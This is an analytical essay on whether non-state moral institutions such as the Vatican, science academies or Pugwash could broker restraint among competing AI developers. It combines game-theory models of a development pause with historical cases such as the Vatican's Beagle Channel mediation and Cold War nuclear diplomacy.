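# Could Churches, Scientific Academies or Humanitarian Bodies Broker Restraint Between Competing AI Developers?

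## The race between AI developers and the jobs a broker can do

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete for customers, investors and computing power, and during 2026 several of their leaders argued publicly that the work was moving too fast to be safe. They were asking for restraint, which means not doing something a developer could do, such as training a stronger model, releasing it, or letting AI systems take over the development of the next one. A moratorium, or more loosely a pause, is an agreed temporary stop to a kind of work.

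Rivals who would both like restraint but do not trust each other sometimes use a broker, a third party that helps them reach or keep an agreement. Powerful governments often act as brokers because they can pay for a settlement or threaten whoever breaks it. Other brokers have had no such means. A pope mediated between Argentina and Chile when they were close to war, and Soviet and American scientists discussed nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings. Whether institutions like these could help AI developers hold back together depends first on why the developers do not hold back already.

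### Why a worried developer keeps building

No law requires a frontier developer to go at full speed. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, but listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written at length about the dangers of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI means giving up its benefits or leaving the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. His answer was to compete at the front and behave carefully there, so that other companies would have to compete on safety too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he conceded that this strategy works best for the company in the lead, and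 that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted a slower pace.

A great deal of money is also at stake. Reuters (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had just raised funds at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

The best evidence that rivalry changes what a developer does, and not only what its executives say, is the history of Anthropic's safety rules. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, the company's original policy promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, instead has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. PC Gamer's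 *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the reasoning that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic has an obvious interest in this explanation, but it did give up a promise it was well known for and named its competitors as the reason.

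In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to mistrust, since no developer could be confident that the others would follow. That may be right, but it assumes that the developers wanted to pause. Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. A broker could have done little about that. By January 2026 the wish to pause did exist. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would favour a pause if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

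### What a credible pause would need

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the most explicit list of conditions from a frontier developer. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote the essay for the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, in June 2026. It discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human direction. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but that its model Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems. If AI took over the remaining work, human oversight might not keep up.

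A meaningful pause, on this account, has to meet these conditions:

- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier take part, and they are in more than one country.
- All of them stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have really stopped.
- The agreement fixes in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

The first condition is needed because one company could stop tomorrow, but the main effect would be a new front-runner, and everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime. Verification (checking by agreed means that each party is doing what it promised) is the hardest part. Anthropic judged the problem worse for AI than for missiles because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips and electricity it uses have many innocent purposes, and whoever carries on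 in secret may inherit the lead. The essay cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can build inspection regimes, but adds that such regimes took decades.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* rightly called the company "short on specifics". The company's essay requires a trigger but doesn't propose one, and it doesn't name an adjudicator. It also doesn't address competition law, which Felstead warns may forbid rivals to make such an agreement.

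Anthropic would have had trouble filling those gaps itself, because it is one of the competitors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), written in Shanghai less than two weeks after the essay, stressed that the company had filed for its share sale only days before calling for everyone to slow down. When Amodei renewed the appeal in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei's company was currently winning the race. These remarks don't show that the proposal was bad, but they do show how a proposal is received when it comes from a competitor, which creates an opening for a broker with no commercial stake.

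### Two games with nearly the same numbers

How much such a broker could achieve depends on what stops the developers from pausing. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. The payoffs are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a developer, all things considered. If both pause, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. A developer that pauses alone gets 0. The payoff from racing alone determines which of two possible obstacles stops them from pausing.

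| A | B | Prisoner's dilemma: payoffs to A, B | Assurance game: payoffs to A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pauses | pauses | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| pauses | races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| races | pauses | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| races | races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a lone racer gets 4 because it takes the market. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is better by 1 whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they could have had by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses that name for the developers' position. Trust does not help here, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would pause.

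Now suppose that a lone racer gets only 2, because racing risks a disaster that would ruin everyone, including the racer. Pausing together is now the best outcome for both, and A's only reason to race is doubt that B will pause. Let p be the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p. Pausing is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, which means p is at least 50%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

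The trust each developer needs in the others rises steeply with the number of developers. If there are six, and the pause fails unless all six join, each needs at least a 50% chance that the other five will all pause. If those five decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be about 87% likely to pause, since 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5. At 80% each, the chance that all five pause is only about 33%, and racing is the better bet. Much of the difficulty comes from assuming that the developers decide independently. If the five would either all pause or all race, a 50% chance that they pause is enough again. An event at which all six commit at the same moment could therefore help a lot, even if nobody there persuades anybody of anything new.

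Researchers disagree about which game describes AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma as the view of people who favour racing, then disputes it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

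The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have worked out when each picture holds. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed of development, anywhere from a full stop to flat out. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate g, where flat-out development has speed 1. Once the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it is to race:

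- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to the safe pace for good, and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and racing everywhere no longer is.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. But if the rival would respond by slowing down too, both could stay on the safe path. In this middle band, even a broker who can only change what the firms expect of each other could change the result.

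It is unclear whether AI is in the middle band. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states instead of two firms and assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They too found a zone in which both sides would pause if they trusted each other, and they judged the room for a moratorium to be limited at present, though growing. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.) In their model, racing is the only stable result when the rivals are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe. In a lopsided case, the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the laggard takes the opportunity to race. A broker's reassurance would not help there, because the laggard wants to race even if the leader pauses.

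Developers' incentives also depend on how far ahead they look. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the unsafe choice pays more in every round, whatever the opponent does. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety collect 59 points each. Two who never choose it collect 68 each, unless the risk they have built up wipes them out. If the chance of that is above about 13%, the safe pair does better on average. Executives who plan for the next product release may therefore see different incentives in the same facts than executives who plan for the next ten years.

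### Penalties, and who can impose them

If the developers are in the prisoner's dilemma, a pause can hold only if something changes the payoffs. Suppose A and B have agreed to pause, an inspector catches a cheat with probability d, and a cheat who is caught incurs a penalty F. Racing against a rival who keeps the agreement is now worth 4 − dF, and pausing is worth 3, so the pause can hold if d × F is at least 1. If detection is certain, a penalty of 1 is enough. If the inspector catches one cheat in four, the penalty has to be at least 4, and if one in ten, at least 10. Better inspection can make up for a weaker penalty, and vice versa, but the pause can't hold if either d or F is zero.

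Penalties also help in the assurance game, where an expected penalty of one half cuts the confidence A needs in B's restraint from 50% to 25%.

A trusted broker can change beliefs, but a penalty has to come from someone with power, such as a court, a government, a chip supplier or a large investor. A church can hurt a company by embarrassing it, but probably much less than losing the lead in AI would.

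Each developer can punish a rival that cheats by going back to racing. If the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, a developer that cheats gains 1 in that round, but if its rival then races forever, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain if each round counts for at least a third as much as the round before it. Fudenberg and Koh proved a similar result for their own model, where the threat of a permanent race can hold both firms to the safe pace. The threat works only if the rival notices the cheating. When they let firms hide new models for a time before deployment, they found that in part of the middle band pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before anyone can respond. An inspector with no power to punish can therefore still matter a good deal by reporting cheating to the rivals, who can punish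 it. This reasoning fails if one secret sprint can settle the contest for good, which is what people fear from recursive self-improvement.

Better inspection can also undermine restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied firms that cannot restart once they stop. When each has little trust that the other is rational, both race until disaster comes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection then makes each firm more inclined to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, because it loses less by waiting. Up to a point, more transparency can therefore destroy an agreement that would otherwise have held. A broker might avoid this by having everyone stop on the same date.

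### The jobs a broker can do

Brokers do quite different things, and some jobs ask much more of them than others.

- Host the rivals. The broker supplies neutral ground and a reason to come. Often the guests are people close to the decision-makers who do not speak for them; diplomats call such unofficial talks Track II.
- Carry messages, so that neither side has to make the first concession in public. Hosting and carrying messages together make up good offices, in which the broker proposes nothing of its own.
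- Propose terms, which the rivals may refuse. This is mediation. In an AI pause the mediator could suggest the trigger and the end point that Anthropic left blank.
- Write a standard. Here the rivals need not negotiate with each other at all. The broker publishes a rule, for instance on what counts as a paused training run, and each developer adopts it or explains why not.
- Verify that the parties are keeping their promises, and report what it finds.
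- Arbitrate, which means that the rivals agree in advance to accept the broker's decision. Anthropic's adjudicator would have this job if the developers made its rulings binding.

Good offices and mediation depend on trust and discretion, and a moral institution may well have more of both than a government or a rival developer. Writing a standard takes expert knowledge. Verifying a pause would require permission to enter the data centres and engineers who can read the records of a training run, whom a church would have to borrow.

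Others are already moving into that work. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the access of an employee, much as banks do with their supervisors, and named METR, a group that tests AI models, as a candidate. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 6 December 2026 that AI companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. An auditor who checks one company's safety controls could later check promises between companies. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That auditor would be both verifier and arbitrator, and the developers would have to trust it a great deal.

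### How far moral institutions stand apart from states

A moral institution is a body whose influence rests on trust and ethical standing rather than force, money or legal command. It is non-state to the extent that no government can direct it, close it or cut off its funding. Almost none of the candidates fully meets that test. For AI, the governments that matter most are those of the United States and China, because if a broker depends on one, the other will see it as biased.

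The Pugwash conferences come closest to independence from governments. They have no basis in a treaty, and scientists attend as individuals, although Soviet scientists needed the state's permission to travel to them. Academies of science have closer ties to governments. The US National Academy of Sciences is a private body, but it has a charter from Congress and does much of its work under contract to federal agencies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is part of the state. Academies elsewhere often depend partly on public money, even where they choose their own members and write what they like.

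The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law, but states wrote its mandate. The Geneva Conventions name it and give it wartime tasks such as visiting prisoners of war, and governments provide most of its budget. No treaty gives it a comparable role with AI companies, so with them it would have to rely on its reputation alone.

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is legally much like a state. It signs treaties, exchanges ambassadors with most of the world's governments and sits as an observer at the United Nations. This gives a pope's envoy access to foreign ministries that no academy has, but no way to make anyone keep a promise.

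## The Vatican between states: the Beagle Channel and nuclear arms

The Holy See's clearest success as a broker was in the dispute between Argentina and Chile over Picton, Nueva and Lennox, three barren islands at the southern tip of South America. In December 1978 the two countries, both military dictatorships with overwhelmingly Catholic populations, nearly went to war. They signed a treaty at the Vatican almost six years later.

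The quarrel went back to a boundary treaty of 1881, which gave Chile every island south of the Beagle Channel and gave Argentina the islands in the Atlantic, but didn't say where the channel ends. Chile held that it continues east past the three islands, which would put them to its south. Argentina held that it turns south before reaching them, which would put them in the Atlantic. In 1881 an island gave its owner rights to only three miles of sea. By the 1970s the law of the sea was moving towards economic zones of 200 miles, so owning the islands could bring rights to a large area of the South Atlantic, with its fish and, as both governments believed, its oil.

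### The arbitration that Argentina rejected

The two countries first tried arbitration, agreeing in 1971 to be bound by the British Crown's decision. Five judges from the International Court of Justice heard the case. Their award, which Britain announced on 2 May 1977, gave all three islands to Chile and allowed nine months for carrying it out. Argentina spent those months trying to reopen the question of the islands in direct talks, and on 25 January 1978 it declared the award void.

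The award had a treaty, a court and a great power's name behind it, but Argentina rejected it and nobody forced it to comply. *La diplomacia multilateral de Estados Unidos durante el conflicto del Beagle* (Cortés Díaz, 2022) examines American diplomatic telegrams from that year and finds that Washington made no official comment, because it wanted to encourage a peaceful solution and thought that punishing Argentina would not help.

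Presidents Jorge Videla of Argentina and Augusto Pinochet of Chile set up joint commissions in February 1978. These ran out of time at the end of October with the islands still in dispute, and both armies mobilised. Chile wanted to go to the International Court of Justice, but Argentina said unofficially that it would treat doing so as a cause for war. Chile then suggested mediation, and Argentina accepted.

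*The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*, a case study by Laudy that draws on interviews with negotiators from both sides, describes how the foreign ministers met in Buenos Aires on 12 December and agreed within minutes on the Pope as mediator. Later that day, while the Chileans were preparing the papers, the Argentine minister telephoned to say that his country's ruling military junta had stripped Videla of his authority. *De la Crisis del Beagle al Acta de Montevideo de 1979* (Alles, 2011) analyses the episode as a "two-level game", in which a government bargains with its rival and with its own factions at the same time. Videla wanted a settlement with Chile but could not get his colleagues to accept one.

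### Samorè's mission

Argentina then prepared to seize the islands. Videla told Pio Laghi, the Pope's ambassador in Buenos Aires, that extremists in the junta would replace him if he did not order the invasion. According to a report Laudy cites, the invasion was due on 22 December, but bad weather delayed it by a day.

John Paul II had been pope for about two months when, in Laudy's account, he told both governments on 23 December that he was sending an envoy. But according to the telegrams that Cortés Díaz used, the Vatican diplomat Agostino Casaroli proposed an envoy to the two countries' ambassadors on 21 December, and the Americans heard at 8:15 that evening that Argentina had accepted. Chile's acceptance followed fifteen minutes later. If the telegrams are right, Argentina had agreed to receive the envoy before the day set for the attack, so the popular account of a papal message halting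 an invasion at the last hour is too simple. The danger was not over, though. Hernán Cubillos, Chile's foreign minister, suspected that only Videla had agreed and that the navy would attack anyway.

The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, told reporters on landing in Buenos Aires on 26 December that he was neither an arbiter nor a mediator and had come to offer his good offices, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Vatican in bid to end Beagle row*. He made four trips across the Andes in under two weeks. He took care to spend as much time with Pinochet as with Videla, although Cubillos recalled that the visits to Chile had almost no substance after the first. Most of the obstacles came from Buenos Aires. Argentina wanted both sides to treat the 1977 award as void, limit the agenda, and accept in advance that a line through Cape Horn divided Chile's ocean from Argentina's. Chile refused. Samorè carried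 proposals between the capitals and eventually began to draft his own, so he was doing some of a mediator's work before anyone had appointed him mediator.

The junta gave way on 5 January 1979, and three days later the foreign ministers met Samorè in Montevideo to sign. Their agreed text asked the Holy See to mediate. It did not mention troops, because Samorè feared that the subject would drive off the Argentine hardliners. But he also believed that the talks could not survive with two mobilised armies facing each other, so he wrote an extra passage and showed it to the ministers only when they arrived. In the *Act of Montevideo* (1979), Samorè accepts the request for mediation but asks the two states to promise not to use force against each other, to return gradually to the military situation of early 1977, and to avoid measures that might "impair harmony in any sector". The Argentines deliberated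 for a long time before signing; refusing would have meant a public break with the Pope's envoy.

The Act does not provide for inspectors, a timetable for the withdrawal or a penalty for breaking the promise. But armies are hard to hide, and Chile had help watching Argentina's. George Landau, the American ambassador in Santiago, later said he had passed the Chileans information about Argentine troop movements during the crisis, with Washington's knowledge.

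### The part played by Washington

Time's *LATIN AMERICA* credited Samorè with having "pretty well averted the danger of war". The United States had also spent much of 1978 trying to get American and European states to act together, with little success. In early December it told its embassy in Rome to warn the Vatican that war was imminent and that only the Pope's moral authority could prevent it. Laghi had already explained that the Pope was reluctant to step in and would do so only if lives were about to be lost.

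Meanwhile, other governments were warning against an attack. West Germany told Argentina that their cooperation on armaments would end if Argentina started the fighting. President Carter wrote to both presidents on 15 December that the United States would speak out against any aggression. Six days later General Roberto Viola, the commander of the Argentine army, told the American ambassador that military action was the only option left. The U.S. Department of State replied the same day, in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Argentina*, that the United States would regard the occupation of even uninhabited islands as aggression and that the matter would have to go to the Organization of American States at once. The ambassador could not reach Viola and gave the message to an aide.

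Cortés Díaz concludes that the United States had to use its weight as the dominant power in the region. But several negotiators told Laudy that Washington had very little leverage, since it had already suspended arms sales to both countries over human rights. Every one of them said, mostly without qualification, that the two countries would have gone to war if the Vatican had not intervened. Participants in a successful negotiation may overstate the mediator's role, but these negotiators came from both sides, and the evidence of invasion plans supports their account.

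The two accounts can be reconciled. By mid-December the Americans had concluded that the Argentine hawks had gone too far and that the government was looking for a way to avoid war and save face. Foreign warnings gave it a reason to retreat, and the Pope's involvement let it do so respectably. An Argentine general would have found it much harder to tell nationalist officers that he had yielded to Jimmy Carter than to the Pope.

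### Five years of talks in Rome

The mediation opened at the Vatican on 4 May 1979. A letter from the Vatican (2008) described the two governments' request as far beyond the Vatican's normal diplomatic practice. Samorè kept the delegations apart. He questioned each one at length, removed inflammatory language from its proposals before passing them on, and promised that no concession would bind anyone until there was a treaty. He insisted on secrecy so that newspapers could not turn every concession into a scandal. He started with easier subjects such as fishing and navigation, left out Antarctica, and at times told a delegation not to raise the subject it cared about most.

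None of this brought the two sides closer on the islands. In 1980 Samorè asked each delegation for a complete settlement plan, and the plans were as far apart as ever. On 12 December the Pope presented his own. Chile would keep all the islands, and Argentina would have navigation rights and limited facilities on them. The surrounding waters would form a "Sea of Peace", with a narrow Chilean belt and a much wider Argentine one, in which the two countries would share resources, research and care of the environment.

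Chile accepted the terms in January 1981. Keesing's (1981) quoted Pinochet as saying that they were not entirely satisfactory but that Chile had accepted them because of the Pope's "moral force". The terms also gave Chile the islands, which must have made them easier to accept. Sources differ on Argentina's response. Keesing's reported that Argentina conveyed its rejection on 25 March 1981. Laudy writes that it sent a note of serious objections that month but never formally replied, though the negotiators he cites confirmed that Argentina had found the plan totally unacceptable. By contrast, the same government had readily declared the British award void in 1978.

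For the next three years the Vatican mostly kept the talks alive. In the spring of 1981 the two countries arrested each other's officials and Argentina closed the border. Samorè set aside the dispute over the islands and worked only on this crisis. The Pope, who was recovering from an attempt on his life, appealed to both governments, and they soon released their prisoners and reopened the border. In January 1982 Argentina announced that it would not renew a treaty that allowed either country to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. That put pressure on Chile to sue before its right expired, which might have led to war. Samorè's team worked on this problem for nine months, until the two sides agreed to extend the treaty for the Beagle dispute alone.

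In April of that year Argentina had invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it also claims, and by June it had lost the war. The defeat discredited the junta and its attempts to take territory by force. Samorè died in February 1983. That July a Chilean negotiator, Santiago Benadava, met the Argentine ambassador to the Netherlands, Julio Barberi, in The Hague, and they wrote an unofficial paper that simplified the Pope's plan. Argentina would give up its claim to the islands and the facilities on them. Chile would give up its share in the Argentine part of the sea and accept a narrow belt of its own.

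Raúl Alfonsín, elected president of Argentina after promising to end the conflict with Chile, took office in December 1983. The delegations now met directly and did most of their work in South America. Casaroli, by then the Vatican's secretary of state, gave them a final proposal on 11 June 1984 and said that a refusal would end the mediation. Both sides accepted. Argentine voters approved the treaty in a non-binding referendum on 25 November, and the foreign ministers signed it four days later.

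### How much the mediator achieved

The final treaty left the islands with Chile, as the British award had done in 1977, but changed who controlled the surrounding water. The Vatican had separated that question from ownership of the islands, so Argentina could gain control of water even though it lost the islands. Laudy considers this separation the critical step, and one that the arbitral court could not have taken because its job was to answer a narrow legal question.

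But a good formula could not settle the dispute while the junta ruled. Chile would have gone to court, knowing that this probably meant war, rather than give up any of the islands, and Argentina would have fought rather than accept none, so no terms could satisfy both. Key Argentine negotiators told Laudy that agreement was impossible until Alfonsín took office. Di Renzo (2021), in *Entre el Acta de Montevideo y la "transición democrática"*, likewise holds that Argentina's domestic politics and the efforts of international actors tipped the balance towards peace.

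The Vatican therefore deserves a large share of the credit for preventing war in 1978 and for keeping the talks going through 1981 and 1982. It deserves much less for the change of mind that made a treaty possible, which came from a lost war and an election. Its patience was useful because delay did the two countries little harm, since the islands would still be there when the talks ended. Two AI developers who kept training stronger models while they talked would benefit far less from a patient mediator.

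The Pope's influence over the two juntas also came from their citizens' Catholic faith, a source that would not transfer easily to other settings. When Chile drew up its list of acceptable mediators, Cubillos wanted one whose suggestions "had power behind them", and he counted moral power as power. Samorè used the press to scold the leaders, and the Church organised peace rallies, pilgrimages and special masses. Even dictators on poor terms with the bishops had to consider how their Catholic citizens would react to an insult to the Pope.

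### Nuclear weapons: the appeal of 1962 and the test ban

The Holy See's record on nuclear weapons is longer than its record in the Beagle dispute, but its effects are much harder to establish. In October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, John XXIII publicly begged governments to hear humanity's cry for peace. Crisis Magazine's *A War Prevented*, a Catholic account, argues that the plea let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw as a man of peace rather than a coward, and notes that he agreed to remove the missiles two days later. The appeal may well have made the retreat easier to present, but the case rests on timing. The same article mentions that Kennedy secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey, and a concession of that size better explains Khrushchev's decision.

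Pax Christi USA (2024), a Catholic peace organisation, goes further and says that John "secretly played a key role" in the crisis. It relies on a book by Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, a group that campaigned against nuclear testing. Cousins did carry messages for the Pope. According to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, John wanted better relations between the Vatican and the Soviet government and asked Cousins to talk to Khrushchev. Cousins arranged to see Kennedy in November 1962 before he left, and saw Khrushchev in Moscow that December and again the following spring.

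Cousins therefore travelled on an errand for the Pope, with Kennedy's knowledge, and also to pursue a cause of his own, a ban on nuclear tests. The Pope's errand led the Soviet Union to free Josyf Slipyj, the imprisoned head of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church. Cousins had taken part in the efforts to release him. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

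Cousins (1971), in *The improbable triumvirate*, credited the new hopefulness of 1963 largely to the "strange and magnificent interaction" of Khrushchev, Kennedy and Pope John. Later writers rely heavily on this book, which is a participant's memoir. When an interviewer for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) asked about the Khrushchev meetings, Cousins began by asking whether the interviewer had seen the book. The historian Peter Kuznick, in American University's *Norman Cousins*, separately supports part of the story by describing Cousins's role in Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, which opened the way to the treaty, but this account offers little evidence of the Pope's role.

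Khrushchev also had his own reasons. For five years the Soviet Union had refused any treaty that did not also ban underground tests. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that he dropped this demand under the same pressures that had led him to put missiles in Cuba. One of his worries appears in a later instalment of the memoir, which the Ukrainian magazine Patriyarkhat reprinted as *The improbable triumvirate*. In it, Khrushchev complains to Cousins that the Chinese have done everything they can to misrepresent the Cuban crisis. Meanwhile, scientists from both sides had been arguing for years about how to detect a secret test. The Pope helped open a private line between two leaders who each had some use for one. These accounts do not show that the treaty would have failed without it.

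### Statements, delegations and a treaty without nuclear powers

In his 1963 encyclical *Pacem in Terris*, a formal papal letter, John XXIII asked for a ban on nuclear weapons and for disarmament under "an effective system of mutual control". His successors repeated the demand, and in the 1980s they had help from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a body of researchers whom the Pope appoints, not all of them Catholic. Wiaterek's *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?* describes the Academy as a neutral forum where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain exchanged ideas on nuclear questions. Early in that decade, the Academy issued statements on the effects of nuclear war, and John Paul II sent its members to present the findings to heads of government.

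Few academies could have got those meetings. But a meeting does not by itself change policy, and governments that already employed weapons scientists did not need visitors to tell them what the weapons could do. The Academy's contribution was probably to the public debate, where a statement by scientists under the Pope's name would have been hard to dismiss as one side's propaganda.

The Holy See was also among the first to ratify the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments adopted in 2017. It has no nuclear weapons, so it gave up nothing by ratifying. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has so far bound only states that were already forgoing the weapons, and it has not changed the nuclear powers' incentives. Supporters hope it will stigmatize nuclear weapons over time, as earlier bans did with other arms.

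### Cuba in 2014, Ukraine since 2025

The Vatican had an easier task when the United States and Cuba restored diplomatic relations. The two governments had been negotiating in secret, mostly in Canada, before Pope Francis wrote to Barack Obama and Raúl Castro in 2014 and the Vatican hosted their delegations. Both presidents thanked him when they announced the deal that December. Francis had encouraged two leaders who already wanted a deal and given them a trusted place to confirm it. He had no way to protect it afterwards, and Donald Trump reversed part of it during his first term.

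The Holy See has been willing to host peace talks between Russia and Ukraine, but none have taken place at the Vatican. Within two weeks of Leo XIV becoming pope in May 2025, Trump and several European leaders had asked the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, to find out whether the Vatican would host talks. The German broadcaster DW reported that Leo confirmed he was willing. By September he had told the Catholic news site Crux that a role as mediator was "not as realistic as the first one", meaning the Holy See's role as a voice for peace, according to Ukrinform's *Pope acknowledges Vatican mediation to end Russian war unrealistic*. The National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the 'AI Arms Race'?* reports that he said the Holy See lacked the political leverage to bring the two countries to the table. That December he suggested Italy as the intermediary, with the Holy See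 encouraging it, according to the USCCB's *Dialogue, diplomacy can lead to just, lasting peace in Ukraine, pope says*.

Leo lacked most of what had helped Samorè. Samorè arrived before the shooting started, and his task was to keep two armies from fighting. Leo was offering to host talks between two countries that had been at war for more than three years. Most believers in both are Orthodox, so neither government has a large Catholic public to answer to if it refuses the pope, and the churches are themselves part of the dispute. The theologian Massimo Faggioli, quoted in Religion Watch's *Vatican seeking new diplomatic role under Leo XIV*, thinks the problem extends beyond this war. In his view, states may accept peacemaking by Catholic organisations, but they do not accept the Holy See itself "as a real mediator between countries at war".

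The 1978 pairing of threats with Vatican good offices did return in August 2026. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Pope's foreign minister, went to Moscow to offer dialogue and humanitarian cooperation while the director of the CIA was quietly delivering warnings there. In *CIA and Vatican visits converge in Moscow with messages on Ukraine*, Giangravé reports that one Vatican expert compared the two visits to a "good cop, bad cop operation". This time the combination did not stop the fighting. Leo was still asking Russia and Ukraine to sit down together on 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pope urges Russia, Ukraine to sit down and discuss how to end war* (2026).

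## Soviet and American scientists: Pugwash and the monitoring of nuclear tests

When Norman Cousins was carrying messages for the Pope in 1962 and 1963, Soviet and American scientists already had regular meetings of their own. These grew out of a statement on the danger of nuclear weapons that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London in July 1955. The statement, signed by Albert Einstein and other leading scientists, called on scientists to meet. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, gathered in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, Canada. Later conferences were held all over the world but kept the village's name.

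### How Pugwash worked

The founders wanted to reach governments and made little effort to win over the public. A small Continuing Committee ran the conferences and decided whom to invite, often on the recommendation of people who had already attended. It began with five members, one of them Soviet. Attending one year did not entitle anyone to attend the next. Each conference lasted three to five days. Participants read one another's papers beforehand, argued about them in private, and were not to reveal outside the room who had said what. The committee also set aside small rooms for unplanned meetings and arranged banquets, concerts and walks for the spare hours.

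Talk among scientists was of little use unless somebody repeated it to people in power. The Soviet members could do that easily. They belonged to their country's scientific and political elite, and the state picked people it thought reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Joseph Rotblat in Britain and Eugene Rabinowitch in the United States, who did much of the organising, were outsiders whom their governments distrusted.

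This changed after a conference in Moscow in 1960, as officials in Washington and London began to see Pugwash as another way of communicating with the Soviet side. People close to Western governments started to attend, including Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. Pugwash had become a Track II forum, like the talks that Western and Chinese AI scientists hold today.

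Money was a problem from the start. In a chapter of *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (edited by Kraft and Sachse, 2020), Sachse writes that within days of Russell's announcement, Cyrus Eaton, a steel and railway magnate from Cleveland, offered to pay for a conference if the scientists held it at his lodge in Pugwash. Russell's circle did not want a gift with conditions and planned to meet in New Delhi, but the Suez Crisis of 1956 made travel there too uncertain, so they accepted Eaton's offer. He alone funded the first two conferences. For the third, in Austria, he gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that the organisers collected for American travel, and his office did most of the typing and paperwork.

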